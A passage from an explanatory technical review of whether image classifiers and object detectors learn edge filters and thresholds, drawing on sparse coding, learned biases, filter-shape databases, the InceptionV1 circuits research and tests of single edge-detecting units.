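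The condition is demanding. With μ = 0.1, equal coefficients and no noise, k must be below 5.5, so up to five patterns may be active around a patch. If the smallest coefficient is half the largest, the limit falls to two. The limit is even lower for edge filters. A convolutional dictionary contains every filter at every position, and the inner product of a Sobel filter with a copy of itself one pixel further down is 2/3 after scaling. k must then be below 1.25, so only one copy may be active in each neighbourhood, but an edge several pixels long would normally need several copies in a row. Neighbouring copies overlap less in layers that skip positions. However, Papyan and colleagues checked their theory on signals they had constructed to fit the model, not on a trained detector's response to photographs. Their identity between a ReLU and one-sided soft thresholding is exact for any network,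 but their guarantee that the thresholds recover the true patterns may well not hold for most networks.

### Smooth activations and softmax

Many current detectors use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. YOLOv8 and YOLO11 use SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and transformer backbones commonly use GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Both functions stay close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. At inputs of −3, −1, 1 and 3, SiLU gives −0.14, −0.27, 0.73 and 2.86, while ReLU gives 0, 0, 1 and 3.

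SiLU and GELU don't switch from one rule to another at any input, so under a strict definition neither thresholds. Weak and negative responses come out small but not zero, and SiLU's output is further below zero for −1 than for −3. The difference from ReLU depends on the scale of the responses. For the raw Sobel sums of 220 and −420, SiLU returns practically the same values as ReLU, 220 and 0. However, normalisation usually brings responses to within a few units of zero, where the difference is most visible. It seems fair to say that these layers attenuate weak responses and that the sparse-coding identity holds for them only approximately.

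Softmax attention, which sets how much each part of an image contributes to another in a transformer layer, is further from thresholding. It converts a list of scores s₁, s₂, … into weights that add up to 1, with the weight of item i equal to e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Each weight therefore depends on all the scores. For example, a score of 1 receives about 5 percent of the weight next to scores of 4 and 0, but 58 percent next to two scores of 0. This makes softmax more like a soft version of keeping the top few candidates than like a comparison with a cut-off.

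Training can still push attention weights very near zero. Odonnat and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add up the first five numbers in a longer sequence, and almost all of its attention went to those five. The network worked on short lists of numbers, but image models use the same formula for attention weights. It learned to select numbers by position, not to apply a general cutoff below which scores stop counting.

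### Biases that learn to reject noise

A ReLU thresholds its input in any network, even one that translates text, so its presence in a detector is no evidence that training preserved anything from older vision programs. The bias can be evidence, because training could have left it at zero or made it positive. If training instead lowered the bias until noise fell below the cut-off, that would be a learned operation with the same purpose as a classical threshold.

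*Local Signal Adaptivity* (Karp, Winston and colleagues, 2021) proved that this happens in a very simple network. Each artificial image consists of many patches. One patch, in an unknown place, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the others contain random noise. The network has to determine which version of the pattern is present. With 1,000 noise patches, the response of the ideal filter would be 1 or −1 on the signal patch and typically about 0.2 on each noise patch. Adding up the responses fails because the noise adds up to about 7. Soft thresholding each response at 0.8 before adding leaves 0.2 from the signal and usually nothing from the noise.

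The network has one trainable filter and one trainable bias, which starts at zero. During training, the noise patches push the bias down and the signal patch pushes it up. Once the filter roughly matches the pattern, the noise pushes harder than the signal until the error rate falls to 1 percent. In a simulation, accuracy rose as the bias became more negative relative to the filter's strength. Training set the cut-off, but the designers built in the soft-threshold shape by tying two opposite ReLUs to the same filter.

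Karp and colleagues also tested a full-sized image classifier, a 10-layer WideResNet, on small photographs pasted onto noisy backgrounds. At the highest noise level, it kept between 97 and almost 100 percent of its noise-free accuracy. A comparison method whose features stay fixed at their random starting values kept between 70 and 93 percent. This fits the theory, but the comparison measures accuracy, not where the classifier's cut-offs lie. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) later obtained similar resistance to noise on the same tasks from a kernel method, once that method could also learn its features. Good accuracy against a noisy background is therefore weak evidence for noise-rejecting biases in particular.

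Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied the biases directly. In their main example, a small ReLU network receives 200 numbers of random noise, one of which has a signal of +3 or −3 added, and has to give the signal's sign. A negative bias is the natural solution, but whether training finds it depends on the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the bias stays close to zero below a critical rate and becomes clearly negative above it. For 200 numbers, the critical rate is about 0.0006, where the experiments show the same sharp change.

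They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and recorded the median bias in its last convolutional layer. The median again became more negative as the learning rate increased. This is the most direct measurement here of a learned cut-off in a realistic image network, and it suggests that the same architecture can learn to threshold or not depending on how it is trained. But a median over one late layer doesn't show which inputs individual units suppress, or whether edge-like filters in the first layer also have negative biases.

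Evidence from image-denoising networks is mixed. According to *A signal processing interpretation of noise-reduction convolutional neural networks* (2023), the biases in such networks act as thresholds that control how much of the signal the activations suppress. In a test on a single photograph, a small network of this kind performed worse as noise increased, as a fixed threshold on a Sobel map does. An adaptive variant and a variant with every bias set to zero were both less affected. The zero-bias variant has no learned threshold, so a network can remove noise without one.

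### Whether classifiers need the threshold

A ReLU can remove weak filter responses, and it treats positive and negative responses differently. Guth and colleagues tested which of these two effects image classifiers rely on. They built a network with fixed wavelet filters (striped filters at several scales and orientations) and trained only the layers that mix channels. Between layers, one version took the modulus of each pair of filter responses, which is the equivalent of an absolute value, and had no biases. The other applied soft thresholding with learned cut-offs, which removes weak responses and keeps the sign of the rest.

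On CIFAR-10, the absolute-value network had an error rate of 11.7 percent and the soft-threshold network 36.7 percent. Adding connections that also passed the unmodified responses forward reduced these rates to 7.7 and 22.5 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the absolute-value network with these connections roughly matched ResNet-18 (30.1 versus 30.2 percent). In a conference poster on the same work, Guth and Zarka (2022) report that replacing the ReLUs in a standard ResNet with soft thresholding also considerably reduces its accuracy, while replacing them with absolute values preserves it.

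Their explanation is that small shifts of an object change the sign of many filter responses. Suppose a striped texture gives +320 in one photograph and −320 in another where it is shifted by a few pixels. The average over the class is 0, which doesn't help to recognise it. Soft thresholding shrinks the values to +220 and −220, which still average 0. Taking the absolute value gives 320 both times, so the average is 320. On this account, much of a ReLU's contribution to classification comes from how it handles sign, and a network can do without removing weak responses.

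Thresholding may still help once something else has separated the classes. According to *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020), a ReLU without a bias can move the class averages apart, and a soft threshold can reduce the variation within each class. Their network reached ResNet-level accuracy with soft thresholds. In the later work, Guth and colleagues attribute that accuracy to other layers in the network, which removed the signs.

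These comparisons all come from classifiers, which benefit from ignoring the exact location of objects. A detector has to place the sides of a box to within a few pixels, and the sign of a response carries some information about location. Even in the classification experiments, accuracy improved when the network could pass signed responses forward, and Guth and colleagues think this was partly because of the location information. A detector might therefore gain less than a classifier from discarding signs, but none of these studies tried the same replacement on a detector.

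## What the learned filters look like

The most direct way to check whether training has produced edge filters is to look at the weights. The best-known example is AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first layer has 96 kernels, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels. Many of them look like oriented stripes when displayed as images, and most of the rest look like blobs of colour.

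The stripes resemble Gabor filters, which are waves multiplied by a bell curve:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

Here x and y are distances from the filter's centre, λ is the width of one light-and-dark cycle, and σ sets how quickly the stripes fade towards the borders. Rotating the pattern gives the other orientations. The phase φ sets where the stripes fall, so not every Gabor-like filter is an edge filter. At φ = 0 one stripe is in the middle, and the filter responds most to a bar. At φ = 90° the two sides of the centre have opposite signs, and it responds most to an edge.

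### Why only the first layer makes pictures

Each weight in a first-layer kernel multiplies one colour value of one pixel, so researchers can draw the kernel as an image. The three weights at each position become red, green and blue values, with a weight of zero shown as mid-grey. The image shows the pattern that the filter responds to most strongly, because among all patches with the same sum of squared values, the patch proportional to the kernel gives the largest weighted sum.

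From the second layer on, viewing a filter's weights as an image no longer shows what the filter detects. As *Detecting gravitational lenses using machine learning* (2022) explains, each weight in a later layer corresponds to a larger region of the image. It also multiplies the output of an earlier filter instead of a colour. Suppose one 3×3 slice of a second-layer kernel has the Sobel weights for horizontal change, and its input comes from a unit that detects horizontal edges. Although the slice looks like an edge filter, it responds where horizontal edges begin, such as at the left end of a line, and does not measure a change in brightness. The kernel also adds up dozens of such slices, and the ReLU between the layers prevents the two layers from being merged into one equivalent picture. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a separate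 technique for showing what the intermediate layers do.

Even first layers don't always contain many edge filters. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained an AlexNet without labels, using groups of similar images that the program found itself. On ordinary colour photographs, most of the first-layer filters captured only colour. When the images first went through a Sobel filter, the learned filters acted like edge detectors, but that network's input already consisted of edges. The same architecture can therefore learn different first layers depending on how it is trained.

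### Filters that transfer between tasks

Yosinski and colleagues (2014) argued that different classifiers learn similar early filters, mostly Gabor filters and colour blobs, while later layers specialise in each classifier's task. To test this, they divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained a network on the man-made half. They copied its first few layers into a second network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the natural half. Copying the early layers barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy fell further as they copied more layers beyond the third.

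In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues repeated the test on newer classifiers and got a different result for the later layers. ResNet50 kept 92.5 percent of its accuracy even with all 49 convolutional layers copied and frozen. A network with 80 percent accuracy, for example, would drop to 74 percent. Smaller ResNets lost much more, about as much as the 2014 network.

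They also tested ConvNeXt, which uses depthwise convolutions. Each channel has its own kernel, and a separate layer mixes the channels. With every depthwise filter copied and frozen, accuracy stayed at 86.9 percent. This test was easier than the ResNet50 test because the layers that mix the channels could still adapt to the new task. In further tests on food, sketches, pets and flowers, filters from larger datasets generally transferred better than filters from smaller ones, even when the subjects had little in common.

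These results make it plausible that a classifier's filters are also useful in a detector, though the experiments used only classifiers. The results also don't show what the filters look like, since a filter that blurs its input could transfer just as well as one that detects edges.

### 1.46 billion filters from 647 networks

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) makes a much broader comparison that includes object detectors. It covers 647 trained networks for 11 tasks, such as classification, object detection, face detection and image generation. The detectors include YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4, SSD, RetinaNet and DETR. Gavrikov and Keuper extracted every 3×3 filter from the networks' ordinary convolutional layers, 1,464,797,156 in total. They count each slice of a kernel as a separate filter, so a layer with 64 input channels and 64 kernels contributes 64 × 64 = 4,096 filters.

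The comparison works as follows.

1. The program divides each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only the shape matters. A Sobel filter and a copy with all its weights halved become identical.
2. It treats each filter as a list of nine numbers, subtracts the average filter, and finds the principal components. These are nine patterns v₁ to v₉, ordered by how much of the variation among filters they explain. Every filter equals the average plus c₁v₁ + … + c₉v₉, for some coefficients c₁ to c₉.
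3. For each group of filters, such as all those from object detectors, it makes a histogram of each coefficient with 70 bins.
4. It measures how far apart the histograms of two groups are.

For two histograms P and Q of the same coefficient, the distance is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over the bins x:

KL(P, Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the histograms are identical. With only two bins, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.04 apart, while (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) are 0.88 apart. The total distance D adds up the divergences for all nine coefficients, weighting each by the share of variation its component explains. For scale, Gavrikov and Keuper retrained a small classifier, ResNet-9, from different random starting weights, and the resulting networks were less than 0.0006 apart.

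Networks for classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation had similar distributions of filters. Object detectors' distributions were, on average, among the closest to those of the other tasks. The clearest outliers were GAN discriminators, networks trained to tell generated images from real ones, whose filters were close to random.

Gavrikov and Keuper also divided each network into ten parts by depth and compared corresponding parts across networks trained for the same task. Object detectors differed mainly in the first tenth, and only marginally after that. Classifiers differed in both their early and late layers. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that early filters are general and late filters are specialised. Part of the early difference may be noise, because early layers have far fewer filters. YOLOv3 has 96 3×3 filter slices in its first layer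 and more than half a million in some later ones.

The similarity between detectors and classifiers is not surprising, since networks for other tasks typically contain a classification backbone, as Gavrikov and Keuper point out. It is also not evidence of edge detection, because the method compares the distributions of filter shapes and does not test what the filters do. Two untrained networks with the same kind of random weights would also appear very similar.

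The collection also leaves out first layers with larger kernels, including AlexNet's and the 7×7 first layer of ResNet50. It therefore lacks the filters most likely to resemble edges in detectors with a ResNet backbone, such as DETR. Many of the filters it includes do almost nothing. On average, 12 percent of the filters in a layer had only near-zero weights, and in about a tenth of the layers more than half did. Rescaling gives the shapes of these filters as much influence on the results as the shapes of strong ones.

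### What detectors inherit from pretraining

A detector that starts from a trained classifier may keep some of the classifier's filters unchanged. DETR's published code, for example, loads a ResNet trained on ImageNet and freezes its first convolutional layer and first group of blocks. Any edge-like filters in that first layer were therefore learned during classification training, before the network was trained to detect objects.

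He, Girshick and Dollár (2019), cited by Babaiee and colleagues, found that networks trained from scratch could match or beat pretrained ones. Their experiments were mainly on object detection, so a detector does not need to start with a classifier's filters to perform well. It may still learn similar filters, but accuracy figures don't show whether it does.

### Depthwise filters resemble a few classical patterns

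In ordinary convolutional layers, kernels beyond the first few layers show little visible structure. Depthwise kernels are easier to read because each has only one slice, which contains the whole spatial operation on its channel. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) examined millions of depthwise kernels from classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that, at all depths, most resemble one of a few simple patterns.

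The researchers first subtracted each filter's average weight and scaled the filter to length 1. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce each filter to a single number between 0 and 1. Decoding numbers across that range produced a series of typical shapes, which they sorted by eye into ten groups. They counted a 7×7 filter as matched if its cosine similarity to one of these shapes was above 0.7, where 1 means an identical shape and 0 means no relation.

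At the threshold similarity of 0.7, the typical shape accounts for only about half of the filter's squared weights (0.7² = 0.49). But a random 7×7 filter would almost never be that similar to any of the shapes, so chance cannot explain the matches.

According to the abstract, the method classified over 95 percent of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 and over 90 percent in ConvNeXt. The share varies considerably between models.

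| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Filters matched |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

Most of the matched filters are not edge-like. In ConvNeXt V2 tiny, the most common type resembles a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, which gives a centre of one sign surrounded by the other. Cross-shaped filters are second. First derivatives of these patterns, which are positive on one side and negative on the other, are third, and second derivatives, which are striped, are rarer still.

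A centre-surround filter responds near edges, but more strongly to spots. A crude one-row version has the weights −1, 2, −1. On the row 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, it gives −80 just before the jump, 80 just after it, and 0 elsewhere. On the bright pixel in the row 10, 90, 10, it gives 160. To find edges with such a filter, a program must also locate where the response changes sign.

Some of the filters that look centre-surround may be blurs, because the clustering subtracts each filter's average before grouping them. For example, the row 1, 2, 1 is a blur, with no negative weights. Subtracting its average of 4/3 leaves −1/3, 2/3, −1/3, which has the same shape as the centre-surround row −1, 2, −1. Babaiee and colleagues separately summed the original weights and found that the sums were centred on zero for the first-derivative filters, as they should be for an edge filter, but were much larger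 for the cross-shaped filters. Many of the cross-shaped filters therefore also pass on the overall level of their input.

The mix of filters also changes with depth. In ConvNeXt V2 tiny, centre-surround and first-derivative filters make up a smaller share of later layers, while crosses increase to almost all the recognised patterns in the last layer. In EfficientNet-B4, crosses are much rarer and first-derivative filters are the second most common type. A first-derivative filter in a late layer detects where a learned feature becomes stronger or weaker, which is not necessarily where brightness changes.

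These networks may need only a small number of filter shapes. *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks limited to eight distinct, frozen depthwise filters lose little accuracy on ImageNet. None of the networks whose filters were clustered was a detector, but detectors with ConvNeXt or MobileNet backbones also contain depthwise layers. Their filters probably cluster in the same way, at least where detector training has not changed them much.

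### Edge-like kernels become rarer with depth

Frija-Altarac found a similar trend in the ordinary convolutional layers of VGG16 and ResNet50. The thesis splits every 3×3 kernel into a symmetric part, which replaces each weight with the average of all the weights at the same distance from the centre, and an antisymmetric part, which is the remainder. A kernel's energy is the sum of its squared weights, and β² is the antisymmetric part's share of that energy. It ranges from 0 for a uniform blur to 1 for a Sobel filter.

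Most kernels in the early layers are antisymmetric (β² of at least 0.75), and symmetric kernels (β² of at most 0.25) become increasingly common in later layers. Antisymmetric kernels respond to changes in a particular direction, while symmetric kernels spread a response out evenly.

The early result is weaker evidence of edge filters than it appears, because random 3×3 kernels also tend to be more antisymmetric than symmetric. According to the formula in the thesis, about 40 percent of them would have a β² of at least 0.75, and only 3 percent would have a β² of at most 0.25. The symmetric kernels in late layers are therefore the clearer sign of training. The antisymmetric part also includes more than edge patterns. For example, a filter for a thin vertical line, with −1, 2, −1 in every row, has β² = 0.5. The layer-by-layer counts cover only the strongest tenth of the channels in the strongest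 tenth of the filters, or about 1 percent of the kernels.

A second, more specific measurement in the thesis treats each 3×3 kernel as a sum of nine basic patterns. One is a uniform average, and two others have the same weights as the Prewitt edge filters, apart from scale. Together, these three hold 79 percent of the kernels' energy in VGG16 and 62 percent in ResNet50, compared with about 33 percent in random kernels. Training has favoured simple patterns, but the total includes the uniform average, which blurs instead of detecting edges.

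### First layers of transformers and YOLO detectors

Vision transformers, now common as detector backbones, also start with filters that can be displayed as images. Their first layer, the patch embedding, computes several hundred weighted sums of the pixels in each patch, one per filter. For RGB patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each filter has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 weights. The layer is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, so it applies each filter at 1,600 positions in a 640-by-640 image, compared with 409,600 for a Sobel edge detector. No ReLU directly follows this layer, so both positive and negative responses pass to the next one.

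Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, published the leading principal components of one model's patch-embedding filters and described them as plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch. However, principal components summarise a whole set of filters, so a component can look like a clean stripe even if no single filter does. Babaiee and colleagues say that the similar patch layer at the start of newer convolutional networks learns Gabor-like filters, but they cite the 2012 AlexNet result for this and did not analyse the layer themselves.

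YOLO detectors typically have small first-layer kernels, measuring 3 by 3 pixels in YOLOv3, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. Kernels of this size can represent a light-to-dark step or a thin line, but not the broad, fading stripes of AlexNet's filters. Gavrikov and Keuper's collection includes YOLOv3's first-layer weights, but the published results combine these weights with those of other layers and detectors.

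Of the networks described here, VGG16 is the most similar to YOLO detectors, as its first layer also applies 3×3 kernels to colour images. Frija-Altarac found that its strongest first-layer filters are typically greyscale edge patterns, in which the red, green and blue slices all point in the same direction. In some of the strongest first-layer filters of ResNet50, the slices point in opposite directions, so the filter responds to a change of colour, such as from yellow to blue. YOLO detectors trained on similar photographs probably have some such filters, but the VGG16 results can't show how many.

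### Resemblance does not establish function

A filter can look exactly like an edge detector and contribute nothing. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the response of a Sobel filter never exceeds 4 × 255 = 1,020, so if the unit's bias is −1,100, the ReLU returns 0 for every image.

Inspecting filters one at a time can also lead to the opposite mistake, concluding that a network doesn't detect edges when it does. Suppose one filter has the weights ½, ½, 0 and another has 0, ½, ½. Both only blur. But if the next layer subtracts the first output from the second, the result is the same as applying −½, 0, ½, which is an edge filter. The ReLU in between changes nothing, because averages of pixel values are never negative.

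Telling such cases apart requires measuring what units respond to and tracing how their outputs combine, which researchers have done in detail for the classifier InceptionV1.

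## Tests of single units and small circuits

Researchers have probably studied the early units of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014, more closely than those of any other vision network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explained the method behind this work, known as the Circuits project, in *Zoom In*. For each unit, they examined which images make it respond, which earlier units feed into it and with what weights, and which later units use its output. A circuit is a small group of units and the weights that connect them. Members of the project sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers by hand into families, such as line, curve and boundary units. They spent only a few minutes on many of the units, and they regard some of the families as merely convenient groupings.

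### From Gabor filters to units that respond to both polarities

Most first-layer units in InceptionV1 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast filters, which respond where one colour meets another. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, one for each edge polarity. Each filter in a pair also responds to edges at positions the other misses. As an edge moves across a striped filter, the weighted sum alternates between positive and negative, and the filter with the opposite weights responds where the sum is negative.

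The second layer's kernels cover a single position, so each unit can only combine the first-layer outputs at that position. Some of these units have positive weights on several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of a pair. They respond to an edge whichever side is brighter, and their response depends less on the edge's exact position. Training has therefore produced an approximation of the absolute value that two opposite ReLUs can compute. The Circuits researchers call these units complex Gabors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex, which respond similarly. Unlike the gradient magnitude, each complex Gabor covers only a limited range of orientations.

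### Lines, curves and sums along a contour

The third layer has 3×3 kernels, so its units can combine edges at neighbouring positions. About a quarter of them respond to a single line longer than one Gabor stripe, and others respond to tiny curves or corners made of short straight pieces. Larger curves, small circles and triangles appear in the fourth layer. The best-studied family is in the fifth layer. Its ten units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at a different orientation.

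Olah and colleagues show how one of these units depends on an earlier, cruder curve unit with the same orientation. A 5×5 grid of weights connects the two, with positive weights along an arc and small negative or zero weights around it. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. Early units for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

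Summing edge strengths along a contour can have an effect similar to Canny's hysteresis thresholding. Suppose a unit adds the edge strengths at five points on an arc and has a bias of −300. Strengths of 120, 70, 55, 90 and 30 add up to 365, so the unit outputs 65, while an isolated speck of strength 70 gives 0. As in Canny's method, weak points count when they belong to a contour with strong ones. But five points of strength 65 would also pass, with a total of 325, whereas Canny's method with a high threshold of 100 would reject them. The unit also returns one number for the whole arc and doesn't mark which pixels belong to it.

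### Changes of texture

Fifteen units in the fourth layer respond to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth or coarse one on the other, such as an animal's fur in front of a blurred background. The researchers, who had not expected to find these units, call them high-low frequency detectors because a fine pattern repeats at a high spatial frequency.

According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), high-low frequency units get their strongest inputs from two groups of third-layer units. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, both largely regardless of orientation. A high-low frequency unit might have positive weights for fine texture on the left and negative weights for it on the right, with the signs reversed for coarse texture. Within each column the weights follow a 1-2-1 pattern, which the article compares to the Sobel filter.

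The unit performs something like the gradient step of classical edge detection, but on a map of texture instead of brightness. Suppose the fine-texture group outputs 0, 0, 5 in each of three rows, because grass begins on the right. The Sobel weights for horizontal change give 5 + 10 + 5 = 20. In the middle of the lawn, where the output is 5 everywhere, the same weights give 0.

To check this reading, the researchers generated artificial images with a different frequency on each side, then varied the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. The researchers found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet50, always at about 30 percent of the network's depth. An AlexNet trained to recognise places instead of objects also had some likely candidates.

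### Object boundary units

A change of texture often marks the end of an object, but high-low frequency units also respond to changes within one, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. In the fifth layer, other units combine their output with further cues. One unit for vertical object boundaries receives strong positive input from high-low frequency units, edge units, colour-contrast units and units that respond to the ends of lines. It responds to a change of texture across a vertical line in either direction, so polarity is again lost one layer after it first appears.

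Of the 20 fifth-layer units with the strongest connections to the high-low frequency units, eight help detect boundaries. Negative connections make some later units respond less when a texture change cuts through a region that should be continuous.

InceptionV1's boundary units go beyond Canny's method because brightness edges are only one of their inputs. Edge detection is therefore part of the network's boundary detection, but the wiring does not show how much the classifier relies on boundaries, or whether object detectors rely on them.

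### How the researchers tested the curve units

Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence that certain units detect curves, and don't just appear to because someone chose convenient examples. Four of the seven concern the images that make the units respond.

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's response. For the curve units, it always produced curves, even when the researchers also rewarded variety among the images. Among ordinary photographs, clear curves at the expected orientation produced the strongest responses. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, one unit's response fell as the next unit's rose. Drawn curves allowed more systematic tests, and the best ones raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

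For one of the units, a researcher who did not see its responses also sorted more than 800 image crops into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Response strength clearly separated the groups. But the unit responded in only 11 percent of cases, and most of those responses were weak and came from crops without an obvious curve. When responses were weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55 percent of the total. Some of the rest came from faint curves that the researcher had missed.

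The units also respond somewhat to straight edges and corners at a suitable angle, and barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift their response by several standard deviations.

The other three lines of evidence concern the circuit. The incoming weights amount to a plausible method for detecting curves, later units that use the curve detectors' output respond to shapes such as circles and spirals, and a network with hand-set weights can reproduce the detectors' responses.

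### The hand-written network

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units over five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. It combines Gabor filters into detectors for short lines, then combines those into detectors for longer lines and small curves, and finally into full curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the hand-written and trained networks on drawn curves and found that the hand-written units approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

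This is stronger evidence than a picture of a filter, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have produced different responses. It shows that edge filters followed by a few layers of weighted sums and ReLUs are enough to detect curves. The trained units also handle a wide variety of colours and textures, which the hand-written units do not.

This evidence also does not show that the classifier needs its curve units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the same objection to network dissection, a method that matches units to labelled regions of images. A match does not show whether removing the unit would change the network's output for that concept. Olah reports one case in which removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks caused InceptionV1 to misclassify right-facing animals, but that unit belongs to a much later stage than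 the edge and curve units.

### Why a single unit cannot detect every edge

Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, dispute the common claim that first-layer units detect edges. They argue that a real edge detector should respond to any sharp boundary, regardless of its colours or which side is brighter, and prove that no single unit can do this.

The test is to tell edge patches from noise patches. Both are colour patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. An edge patch has a diagonal boundary, and its two halves differ by at least 0.4 in at least two of the three colour channels. A noise patch consists of random pixels.

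For each patch, let Δr, Δg and Δb be the average red, green and blue on one side of the diagonal minus the average on the other. Each patch is then a point in three-dimensional space. In noise patches, random differences mostly average out, and each of the three numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.12. More than 99.7 percent of noise patches therefore fall inside a box from −0.4 to 0.4 in each direction. The edge patches lie outside the box on all sides, because each colour can increase or decrease across the boundary.

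A single unit compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, which divides the space with a plane. No plane can separate the box from everything around it. Weights that do something other than compare the two halves don't help, because the plane then separates patches that have the same three differences and belong to the same class.

Le and Kayal trained several small networks on this task, with 1,000 updates each, and repeated the experiment 25 times.

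| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single unit | 50.2% |
| One hidden unit, then an output layer | 92.0% |
| Two hidden units, then an output layer | 98.5% |
| Three hidden units, then an output layer | 99.9% |

The proof rules out perfect accuracy for the single unit, but the unit can still do better than guessing and better than its score here. If the colours of the edges vary in the same way in every channel, a unit that responds only when Δr exceeds 0.4 would detect at least a third of the edges and reject almost all the noise, for an accuracy of about 67 percent. Training doesn't find this solution because edges of opposite polarity push the weights in opposite directions, and their effects cancel out. A classifier's first layer can avoid this by using separate units for each polarity, as InceptionV1 does.

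### Edge scores in VGG-16

A network with enough layers could combine such units, but training on photographs might not lead it to do so. Le and Kayal therefore ran a similar test on a trained VGG-16, using edges at many orientations and 10,000 edge patches for each orientation. They treated a unit as predicting an edge when its output exceeded a cut-off, and they chose each unit's best cut-off on the test patches, so the scores are upper bounds. The table gives the best unit's accuracy in each layer, from the hardest orientation to the easiest.

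| Layer | Pixels covered | Accuracy of the best unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 56% |
| 2 | 5×5 | 60–63% |
| 3 | 9×9 | 87–98% |
| 4 | 11×11 | 82–97% |
| 5 | 15×15 | 81–93% |

The paper describes this VGG-16 as trained on ImageNet and gives its ImageNet accuracy, but the caption of the results table names CIFAR-10. ImageNet seems more likely, because the discussion of the results also refers to it.

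A minority of units in the third layer respond to edges of a particular orientation and distinguish them well from noise. While 61 percent of the units did better than chance at some orientation, only 18 percent reached an accuracy of 75 percent. Some units' responses also depended heavily on the colours. In 15 percent of the cases where a unit beat chance, the standard deviation of its response across differently coloured edges was larger than its average response.

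The low scores in the first layer have at least two causes: the sign problem in the proof, and the large differences that random noise can produce in a small filter. When a 3×3 filter compares three pixels on the left with three on the right, noise produces differences with a standard deviation of 0.24, twice the value for the whole patch, so a difference of 0.4 is not unusual. The filter may be more useful on photographs than its 56 percent score suggests, because photographs contain many smooth areas where its output would be close to zero. From the fourth layer on, the test becomes less meaningful because the units cover much more than the patch.

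### Units designed to respond to any edge

Le and Kayal also designed a unit that meets their definition. It applies the same kernel w to each colour channel, takes the absolute value of each result, and only then adds them up:

output = Σ αc · |w · (pc − mean of pc)| + b

Here pc is the patch in channel c, αc is a positive weight for that channel, and b is the bias. Subtracting the mean removes the overall brightness, which has the same effect as making the kernel's weights add up to zero. Training still sets w, so the unit can learn shapes other than edges.

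For example, suppose w holds the Sobel weights, each αc is 1 and there is no bias. In one patch, every row of the red channel is 10, 10, 90, every row of the green channel is 90, 90, 10, and blue is constant. The Sobel responses are 320, −320 and 0. An ordinary kernel with Sobel weights in all three slices sums these to 0 and misses the edge. The new unit outputs 320 + 320 + 0 = 640, and gives the same result for the photographic negative, where each value v becomes 255 − v.

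They replaced the first layer of two classifiers with these units and trained the networks from scratch. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images, negatives, and images with shifted colours. "Colour training" means the training images also included colour-shifted versions.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Negative | Colour-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
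| With edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| With colour training | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| With both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 52.4% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| With edge units | 44.1% | 42.5% | 33.6% |
| With colour training | 48.6% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| With both | 42.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |

The edge units lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 8 percentage points without colour training. The smallest loss was about 1 point on CIFAR-10 with colour training. The units greatly improved accuracy on negatives. Much of this improvement is built in, because an absolute value hardly changes when all the differences change sign. On CIFAR-10, turning an image into a negative changed the edge units' output by about one part in ten million.

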